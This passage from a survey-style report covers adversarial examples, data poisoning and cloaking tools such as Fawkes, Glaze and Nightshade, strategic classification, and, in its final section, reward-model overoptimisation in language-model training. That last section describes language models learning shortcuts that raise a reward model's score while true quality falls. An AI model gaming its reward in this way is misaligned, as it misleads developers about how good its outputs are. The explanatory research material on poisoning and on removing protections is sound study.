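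In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted both results. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the data alone cause them. They had argued that removing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They also thought their account of transfer was supported by Nakkiran's examples, which neither transferred nor were useful for training a new classifier.

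Eric Wallace suggested that the second classifier was simply copying the first, as networks can also do when they learn from ordinary images that another network has mislabelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had already proposed that features were copied, and that copied features would help on real photographs only if they were useful there. Their reply seems logically right to me, because copying explains how the second classifier got the features but not why they work on new images.

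The claim in their reply that classifiers trained with the fixed rule follow the faint patterns more than the visible ones looks less certain. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the new classifier gave the correct label for 23.7 per cent of test images and the label implied by the visible content for 40.4 per cent. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the order was reversed, at 33.2 and 27.3 per cent, so the preference evidently depends on the attack.

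*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features behind adversarial examples are not just a product of overfitting to one training set. That is true of the examples used to train a new classifier, but Nakkiran's black and white images show that overfitting alone can also cause adversarial examples.

### Errors are close in high dimensions

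An older explanation attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than to special patterns in the data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input can be close to one that the model misclassifies, even when such errors are rare.

Suppose an image consists of n independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier gets a share p of such images wrong. Whatever the shape of the region where it errs, at least half of all images are within a Euclidean distance of −Φ⁻¹(p) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used earlier for randomised smoothing. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that distance is 2.33, or about 4 per cent of the length of a typical image with 3,072 numbers, which is about 55. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance, to 4.75.

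Real photographs are not spread out like this. Their neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so they occupy a small part of the space, and the calculation can't be applied to them directly. It also doesn't explain the relabelling result, because an image can be close to an error without the change that gets it there containing any information about real frogs. The argument does have a consequence for people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that Nic Ford and colleagues claimed that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples in high dimensions if it makes mistakes on ordinary noisy images.

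### Features that share the same neurons

A more recent explanation attributes adversarial examples to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. This works well when few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many together.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers and must represent three classes, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1) and ship at (−0.8, 0.6). The layer adds up these directions in proportion to the evidence for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of the layer with that class's direction. An image with 1 unit of cat evidence and 0.3 of dog puts the layer at (1, 0.3), so cat scores 1 and dog scores 0.3. If an adversary adds 0.6 units of *ship* evidence, the layer moves to (0.52, 0.66) and the answer becomes "dog", although there is still more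 evidence for cat than for any other class. Adding 0.6 units of dog evidence instead would move the layer to (1, 0.9), and the answer would still be "cat". With three numbers in the layer, each class could have a direction perpendicular to the others, and the attack would fail.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task of the same kind, in which the correct class is always the one with the most evidence. The changes found by PGD closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be identical). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example.

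The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer between networks because the networks arrange classes in similar ways. When classes were active independently of one another, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes were strongly correlated in the data, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

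The evidence from real images is weaker. In image networks with a narrow final layer, the overlaps between classes predicted which other classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that robustness stayed low whatever the layer's width. If overlap between classes in the final layer were the main cause of low robustness, widening the layer should have helped. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but it is much harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which features those layers contain.

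Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they showed that more superposition made attacks more harmful and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. It rebuilt the activity of robust models more accurately, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition.

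Shi and colleagues point to a conflicting result from Leonard Bereska and colleagues, who also used sparse autoencoders but counted features differently, and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause vulnerability in controlled cases, but that nobody has shown how common or necessary this is in ordinary deep networks.

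Superposition and useful non-robust features are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new classifier learned from the relabelled images because the changes to those images combine many individually useful features. They offer this as a theoretical explanation and don't test it.

### Why a robust model's gradients look meaningful

The input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks like noise when plotted as an image, but after adversarial training it often follows the outlines of the object. Tsipras and colleagues observed this in 2019, and the example with cats and dogs shows how it can happen.

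If the two features are independent, the best linear classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance. The visible feature gets a weight of 1 and the faint one gets 0.1/0.0025 = 40. The gradient therefore points almost entirely along the faint feature, at an angle of 83 degrees to the line from the average dog to the average cat. Moving a dog picture in that direction changes its predicted class without making it look any more like a cat.

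Adversarial training acts roughly as if every feature were noisier than it is. Adding 0.25 to both variances makes the weights 0.8 and 0.4 and shrinks the angle to about 21 degrees. Following the gradient now mostly changes what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, showing that the robust classifier's gradient is better aligned with the line between the classes in the worst case. Deep networks are far more complicated, so the proof is only an analogy for them.

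Some methods for explaining a classifier smooth its gradients until they look sensible. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides patterns the model uses. A noisy gradient may accurately describe a model that relies on things people can't see, and an explanation that is both clearer and accurate requires a different model.

### Making and editing pictures with a classifier

A classifier can be used to generate a picture of a cat if following its gradient makes an image look more like one. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues generated images this way with a single robust classifier. They started from a blurred random pattern with roughly the right colours for a class and ran PGD to raise the score for that class. The same procedure turns one kind of object into another when it starts from a photograph, and it can fill in the missing part of a damaged photograph. It is a targeted attack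 with a large perturbation budget. On an ordinary classifier it raises the score just as well, but the result looks like a noisy version of the starting image.

Robustness also helps with *style transfer*, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given picture by matching a network's responses to both. VGG, an older network, does this well, while the more accurate ResNets fail unless they are adversarially trained. To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small change to an image could move each layer's output. VGG's first few layers, which style transfer relies on, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet, although VGG as a whole was not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet. When the researchers used one layer at a time for style transfer, the more robust layers gave better results.

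### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in 2017 for automated decisions such as loans. Their search looks for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − desired output)² + distance(x, x′)

Here λ sets how much weight the search gives to producing the desired output. Szegedy and colleagues solved almost the same problem when they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network classify it as an "ostrich".

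Suppose a bank scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of pounds, subtracting twice their debts in thousands and adding 3 for every bank account. It lends to anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000, debts of £8,000 and one account scores 17. The search could find that the applicant would have got the loan with £1,500 less debt or one more bank account, even an empty one. Both answers are correct about the model. Paying off debt makes the applicant more likely to repay, whereas opening an empty account changes only the score, so the second answer is also an adversarial example.

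Timo Freiesleben argued in 2020 that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals in two ways. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual only has to change the model's output. A counterfactual also has to be as close as possible to the original input, because a distant one explains little, but an attacker may accept a larger change if it still fools the model. In practice, counterfactuals for loan decisions also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

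The smallest change to a photograph that alters an ordinary classifier's output is usually invisible to people. It is a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't help someone understand why the model labelled the photograph a cat. Searching for the smallest change that alters a robust classifier's output gives an edit that people can interpret, but the edit explains the robust classifier, not the original one.

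### Finding a model's flaws

In 2021, Stephen Casper and colleagues found another way to make adversarial changes easier for people to interpret. They changed the internal values of an image generator rather than pixels, which limited the search to patterns the generator could produce. The resulting patches often looked like recognisable textures or parts of objects.

Researchers used adversarial patches to form hypotheses about a classifier. If patches that make it label many different pictures as class A tend to look like an unrelated object B, the classifier may have learned a false association between the two. People can easily read too much into a strange pattern, so the researchers tested this by pasting an ordinary photograph of B into other pictures and checking whether the label changed to A. The photograph was never optimised against the classifier, so if it changes the label to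 A, the association is real.

The method finds associations strong enough to change a model's answer, but it does not measure how often they do so in normal use. It also depends on a person correctly guessing what a patch resembles, and on a generator that can draw the relevant pattern.

### Can adversarial examples influence people?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose the label they thought a machine had given to an adversarial image. In one experiment, the attack changed only about 2 per cent of the pixels, near the edge of the picture, and 87 per cent of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. But these changes were visible, and guessing a machine's label is different from perceiving the image as the machine does. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people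 and machines was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. It dropped almost to chance when the experimenters controlled which images and answers they offered.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had a change of 32 brightness steps meant to make neural networks mistake a cat for a dog, or the reverse. The researchers made these changes using ten networks at once, so that the changes would transfer well, and put a filter in front of each network to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision. As a control, other pictures had the same change turned upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but removes most of its effect on networks.

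The changes influenced people's answers. Veerabadran and colleagues may be reporting on the same data, since the number of people, the design and the control all match. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down changes (95 per cent confidence interval), a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.66).

With only two possible answers, people would also choose "dog" more often if the change just made the cat harder to recognise, so this result doesn't show that the cats looked like dogs. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures of something else, such as an airplane, altered towards either "cat" or "dog". Neither answer was correct, so the change could only affect which wrong answer people chose. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that error rates still differed when people had unlimited time, at 13.5 and 8.9 per cent, which they take as a sign that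 the large changes may have partly covered important details.

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of 2 to 16 steps and let people look as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants:

| Versions shown | Choices above chance (percentage points) | Possible other cause |
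|---|---|---|
| A cat made more or less cat-like to the networks | 3–5 | Sharpening or blurring |
| Another object made more cat-like, or the same change mirrored | 5–7 | One version looks more distorted |
| Another object altered towards one of two different classes | 5–7 | People may interpret the odd question differently |

The third experiment is the most convincing. People chose differently between the same two pictures when asked, for example, which looked more like a sheep than when asked which looked more like a chair, so they can't have been choosing simply by sharpness or distortion.

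The effect on people is tiny compared with the effect on networks. At 2 brightness steps, people in the third experiment made the choice the networks predicted on 52 per cent of trials, against 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used to make the changes. If people noticed the pattern on some trials and guessed on the rest, they noticed it on about 4 per cent of trials. The corresponding figure for the network is 71 per cent. People rarely misnamed a single altered picture, even at 16 steps.

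So the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described do influence people, though only very slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images. They also found that people responded more to changes made with networks based on self-attention, the mechanism behind language models, than to changes made with convolutional networks. The self-attention networks relied more on shape, and the changes made with them followed the edges of objects more closely.

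### Robust models and human categories

Image changes made with robust (adversarially trained) networks affect people far more than those made with ordinary networks. In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo compared the two kinds of change, limiting both to the same Euclidean length. The changes made with ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. Those made with robust networks often changed what people reported seeing, nearly as strongly as they changed the networks' own answers, and could push people towards a class chosen in advance.

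This result is expected if robust gradients follow visible features. It also means that many of the altered pictures were not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because their correct label had arguably changed.

In November 2026 Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks divide the world into classes much as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 of the pictures mentioned earlier, on which two robust models disagree. Ten people then chose between the two models' labels for each picture, such as "lion" and "race car".

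The four models used to make the pictures each agreed with people about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent). The average over the four had to be 50 per cent, because whenever two models gave opposite answers, each person had to agree with exactly one of them. But the design did not force all four to score about the same. If one model had shared people's categories, people would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements with the other models.

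The results for 17 other robust models are easier to interpret because these models were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent. Models that were more robust did not agree with people more often.

Both findings can be true because adversarial training controls a model's answers only very close to its training images, where it removes many of the patterns that people ignore. The generated pictures were further away, where the model's boundary between lions and race cars can fall almost anywhere without being penalised in training.

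## People who alter their own data to influence a model

A spammer and a person hiding from face recognition can use the same mathematics, but many people who oppose the spammer would support the person hiding. They might also support an activist who changes their connections to hide in a social network. Security terms fit these cases badly. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) call the person who alters a photograph the "attacker" and the company that trains on it the "defender", although they note that the company is the one that wants to breach the person's privacy.

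### Cloaking photographs

Clearview AI collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and trained a model that can recognise millions of people without their knowledge. Early attempts to resist such models used evasion, such as printed glasses or stickers on a hat. These are conspicuous, and designing them requires full access to the model. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) uses poisoning instead. It alters photographs before the user posts them, so that a model later trained on them fails to recognise the user's unaltered face, for example in footage from a street camera.

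A face-recognition model first converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, which should be similar for two pictures of the same person. Fawkes picks a photograph x_T of somebody whose features are very different from the user's. It then searches for a change δ to the user's photograph x that solves

minimise over δ: distance(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), with the visible size of δ below a budget ρ

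Φ is the part of the model that computes the features. The user doesn't have the company's Φ, so Fawkes uses a public one and relies on the alterations transferring to the company's model.

Suppose the features are a single number. Clara's real face is at about 2 and David's at 4, and cloaking moves all of Clara's posted photographs to 8. The company gives each new picture the name attached to the closest stored one. A street camera's picture of Clara at 2.1 is 1.9 away from David and 5.9 away from her cloaked photographs, so the model labels it "David". But if a friend has posted an uncloaked picture of Clara at 2.3, that one is closest and the model labels the new picture "Clara".

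Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95 per cent of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. With half of the user's pictures uncloaked, it still worked over 80 per cent of the time when a fake identity was added. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked picture was enough to defeat the protection. The results may differ partly because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues matched each photo to the closest stored picture, as in the example, and did not add a fake identity.

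### A published image cannot be updated

A person trying to evade a camera can choose what to wear after the operator has installed the model, but someone poisoning training data has to act before the model is trained. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't change that copy, but the company can train a new model on it years later. The cloak therefore has to work against every future model for as long as the face stays recognisable, and a model trained on pictures of somebody at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

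Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested cloaking on photographs of 530 celebrities, with one person at a time cloaking all their posted pictures. An ordinary model misidentified the cloaked people 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people. A model trained with knowledge of the cloaking tools made no more errors on cloaked people than on anyone else. They could also detect cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall. They warn that police might take an interest in people who use such tools.

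A company could also wait for a newer model. The original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially affected only the model its designers aimed it at. An update in April 2021 made one newer model fail every time, but it didn't work against another published a month before the update. Users of the original version couldn't recover their privacy by switching to the update, because the first newer model's error rate was 6 per cent when half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one.

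The tests used curated collections of pictures, with only one person cloaked at a time, which may have helped the company. Other choices favoured the person cloaking. All the pictures were already aligned and the same size, so the cloaks didn't have to survive unknown processing by the company. The tests also counted only the model's top answer, whereas the police might look through a list of 50 candidates. Even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people, because a company could limit its training to photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

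### Protecting artworks

Somebody can imitate an artist's style by fine-tuning an open image generator on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory at the University of Chicago, describes a cloak designed to prevent this by moving a picture's features towards those of another style. For example, a cloaked charcoal portrait still looks like a realistic charcoal portrait to people, but the generator treats it as abstract art and learns the wrong style for that artist.

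In surveys of more than 1,100 artists and others in the art community, 92 per cent found the changes small enough not to spoil the work, and 93 per cent rated the protection as successful. In a smaller follow-up, 87.2 per cent still rated it as successful when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, attacked the generator itself. A Nightshade image might look like a car and have a caption that mentions a car, but a model detects the features of a cow. If a company trains a model on enough of these images, it draws cows for everyone who asks for a car. In one test, 50 such images were very likely to produce this result in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading generator at the time. Simply pairing captions with the wrong pictures took 500 to 1,000 images and was easy to detect.

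So few images can be enough partly because their effect depends on their share of the pictures for one word, not of the whole dataset. Only about 0.1 per cent of the pictures in a typical training set are associated with "dog". But even "alien", the rarest of ten popular prompt words, had about 52,000 pictures in a dataset of 600 million, so the poisoned images must also have much more influence than ordinary ones. Their influence is probably greatest when a company updates an existing model on a small batch of new pictures.

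### Does the protection last?

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. Paid raters compared two imitations of the same artist, one from a generator trained on protected pictures and one from a generator trained on unprotected ones. Raters would prefer the imitation based on protected pictures half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

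With the most effective way of getting around the protection, raters preferred the imitation from protected work in a median of at least 40 per cent of comparisons for every tool. If a tool completely ruined a share *s* of the imitations and had no effect on the others, this figure would be 0.5 × (1 − *s*), so 40 per cent would mean that the tool ruined only about a fifth. Even when nobody tried to get around Glaze, the figure was 30 per cent. Hönig and colleagues say that the original results implied at most 10 per cent, and that small differences in how they fine-tuned the generator probably explain the gap.

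Hönig and colleagues used raters who were not artists, because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in these tools. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that ordinary people might buy the imitations. Protection also varied greatly between artists, who had no way to check how well it worked for them.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and could also remove the protection. Removal matters more to artists because it lets a company train on their pictures. A company that only detects protected pictures and discards them is doing what many of those artists want. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) concludes that general-purpose image models are enough to defeat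 such protection.

The Glaze team confirmed some of the results of Hönig and colleagues and released version 2.1 to resist their method. It replied that removing the cloak often removes details of the artist's style, especially in textured work. It mainly objected to the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect and that artists are losing work now. The team had already told users on the project's website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that later techniques might expose artwork it had protected.

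The value of a temporary cloak depends on what the user would do without it. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. In the Glaze survey, 53 per cent of the artists who posted their work online had removed some of it or expected to post less because of AI. False confidence in a cloak could hurt these artists, though many also thought that posting less would seriously harm their careers. An artist who would post anyway loses little by using the tool beyond slight damage to the pictures, and a year of protection may preserve that year's commissions. Temporary protection is less useful for photographs of faces, because a company can keep them until it has a better model.

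### Applicants who respond to a rule

People can also change the data that a finished model uses to judge them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives each application x a score of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. The Contestant sees the rule and may change x to y, at a cost c(x, y).
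3. The Contestant receives f(y) − c(x, y). The Jury is right if f(y) matches the correct answer for the *original* application, h(x).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes the application only if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury has to choose a rule that still works after people respond to it.

The motivating example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. Suppose there are 200 applicants, one for each number of books from 1 to 200, and those with at least 101 are qualified. Each book costs 0.05, and a family will buy at most 39 (1.95) to get its child admitted. If the school admits everyone with at least 101 books, families with 62 to 100 buy enough to get in. The school then admits 39 unqualified children, and its accuracy is 80.5 per cent.

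If the school raises the threshold to 140, a family with 101 books can still reach it by buying 39, but a family with 100 can't. The school then admits exactly the qualified children, but 39 qualified families have to buy 780 books between them just to meet the threshold.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules when the cost of a change is a function of the new position minus another function of the old one, or zero if that is negative. For more general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that there is probably no efficient way to find even a rule that small adjustments can't improve.

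### Gaming and improvement

Buying unread books is *gaming*, because it changes the school's prediction without changing how well the child will do. If the family reads the books and the child learns from them, that is *improvement*. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes the two by what the true outcome would have been if the person had made the change. In the earlier loan example, paying off debt is improvement, while opening an empty bank account is gaming.

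Past data may not show whether a rule will encourage people to improve or only to change their data. Children with many books may do better because of the books, or because their parents are teachers. Unless a school knows which explanation is right, it can't tell whether rewarding children for having more books will help them learn.

The game defined by Hardt and colleagues treats every change as gaming, since it compares the decision with the correct answer for the original application. If buying books had made 10 of the 39 unqualified children ready for the school, the game would still count admitting them as 10 errors. In this report's terms, a gamed application that gets accepted is an adversarial example, because the correct answer has stayed the same. An applicant who has improved and still gets rejected is an over-robust example. A school that makes its rule resistant to every change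 avoids accepting gamed applications, but it also rejects applicants who have improved.

### Higher thresholds cost some applicants more

Now suppose that the school also takes children from a second town with exactly the same spread of books, but where each book costs 0.10. Families there will buy at most 19. The burden in the table is the average cost that qualified families would have to pay to get in:

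| Threshold | Unqualified admitted, first town | Unqualified admitted, second town | Qualified rejected, second town | Burden, first town | Burden, second town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 39 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 140 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The school makes 20 errors with a threshold of either 120 or 140, so the two are equally accurate. At 120, all the errors are unqualified children from the first town who get in, while at 140 they are all qualified children from the second town who are kept out. A school that cares more about excluding unqualified applicants will choose 140, which disadvantages the second town.

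*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) considers two groups whose qualified members have the same features, but where one group finds those features harder to change. It proves that raising the threshold for acceptance never narrows the gap in how hard it is for each group's qualified members to be accepted, and may widen it. Its example is social media, where wealthy people can buy followers while others have to attract them.

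### Groups that change what a model learns

One person's data rarely affects a model trained on millions of people, but a group can influence it by agreeing to change their data in the same way. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to data strikes, in which users withhold their data, and credits Moritz Hardt and colleagues with formalising coordinated changes in 2023. Hardt and colleagues concluded that a very small share of users can be enough to influence a model.

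Suppose a job website has 100,000 profiles and trains a program to predict each freelancer's trade from the text. A group of 300 freelancers, or 0.3 per cent, adds an unusual phrase to their profiles and lists their trade as web design. By chance, 100 other profiles contain the phrase, and none of them list web design. Three-quarters of the profiles with the phrase therefore list web design, so a flexible enough program will learn to label anyone who uses the phrase a web designer.

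In general, if the group makes up a share α of users and a share q of everyone else already uses the phrase, the group wins a simple majority when

α > (1 − α) × q

If 10 per cent of the others used the phrase, 300 people would make up only 3 per cent of the profiles containing it and would fail. A small group can therefore compensate for its size by choosing a rare signal, much as Nightshade relies on the small number of pictures for each word.

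Other groups can easily disrupt the plan. If 500 other people attach the same phrase to "translation", the program will learn that instead. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that, in some experiments on language classification and recommendations, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent when it acted alone to about 25 per cent when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that real campaigns usually consist of several groups with different sizes and strategies, and gives ways for each group to estimate its chances with only partial knowledge of the others. Groups also face free-riders, who hope to benefit without changing their own data.

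### When is a defence justified?

A method that makes a model resistant to altered data works equally well for people searching for missing children and for a stalker, so how well it works doesn't determine whether anyone should use it. One argument is that this depends on whether the model's developer had permission to use the data. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade for use against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work. A company that trains only on licensed pictures should rarely encounter it, so the companies that most need a defence may have the least justification for using one. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers aim to make training on unlicensed data more expensive rather than to break models.

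But the harm can spread beyond the company that ignored the request. Other people repost pictures without the artist's instructions, so a careful company may collect some by accident. Users who ask for a car and get a cow have usually done the artist no harm. Shan and colleagues also found that about 250 separate attacks could leave a generator unable to produce meaningful images of anything.

Defences against gaming are easier to justify when the decision affects other people. If the school has a fixed number of places, each child who gets in because of unread books takes a place from somebody else. Similarly, freelancers who use the phrase may take work from real web designers, and a ring of spammers could use the same method. A defence is harder to justify if the rule measures something irrelevant, or if the defence puts an extra burden on qualified people to prove themselves.

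Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a rule secret does not reliably stop people from gaming it, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, as spammers do by sending test messages. Secrecy also prevents honest applicants from learning what they need to improve or challenging a bad rule.

Researchers who defeat protective tools must also decide whether to publish their results. Hönig and colleagues told the developers first and argued that artists need to know the risks, especially since forgers could already have used existing software. The University of Cambridge says Foerster's team also hopes to encourage better protection, and puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. Early warning of an ordinary software flaw gives the developer time to protect existing users. An update to a tool like Glaze can protect new pictures but not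 the copies that others have already saved, so publishing an attack puts those copies at risk even if the developers were warned.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want laws to restrict face recognition, and the Glaze team describes its tool as a way to protect artists until the law does. The law may be slower to help artists, because copyright protects particular works and not a style. A ban on imitating a style would have to define what counts as a style, whereas a government can ban a company from identifying people in the street without first deciding who owns a face.

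## Training that exploits errors in a reward model

When developers train a language model to get high scores from another model, it often learns shortcuts that raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. This resembles a family buying unread books to meet a school's threshold, except that the family does so knowingly, while shortcuts can emerge in training without anyone looking for them.

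That other model is a *reward model*, a network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, so that better answers get higher scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers, so some of its scores are wrong. Suppose it scores most answers sensibly but gives its highest scores to a few bad ones, which make up one in every 1,000 answers. If a developer generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be one of the bad ones 0.4 per cent of the time. If the developer generates 1,000 answers, the figure rises to 63 per cent.

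This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as another example. A classifier's "cat" score is a fair guide to whether a photograph shows a cat until somebody alters photographs to raise the score.

### The true score rises and then falls

Measuring this effect precisely would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels. Then they optimised answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

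They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Either way, some answers become more likely than they were at the start, and Gao and colleagues measured the size of this shift as

d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised system gives. If each of these answers is ten times as likely as before, KL is 2.3 and d is 1.5. For best-of-n sampling, KL is simply log n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fitted the results:

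best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors lower it later. The table uses the first formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3. A score of 0 is the starting model's average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

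| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), reached here with 43 answers. With about 180,000 answers, the proxy's choice is no better than an answer picked at random. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the gold score falling.

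Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion weights did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, but these were the only two sizes tested.

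For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers move away from its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then 2 points better on average, and one that scores 8 above is 4 points better. Half of the gain in score is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

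The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, such as preferring an answer that only looks right. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern recurring in real training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

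√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. It follows that a developer should let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of M. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, the predicted effect of M fitted the results well, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises the gain by only 40 per cent.

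### How an optimiser differs from an attacker

An attacker looks for an error, whereas reinforcement learning only raises the reward model's score. It does this by improving the answers for as long as that works, so the gold score rises at first.

An image attack also has to stay close to the original photograph to preserve its label. A language model's answer has no original to stay close to, but a reward model has still clearly failed whenever it scores a worse answer above a better one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) consider this clear test for failure an advantage over research on chatbots, where failures are harder to define.

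The third difference is in what the limit applies to. An image attack has a budget for each picture, whereas reinforcement learning shifts the whole distribution of answers, and developers usually charge a price c for the shift. Training then maximises

average score − c × KL

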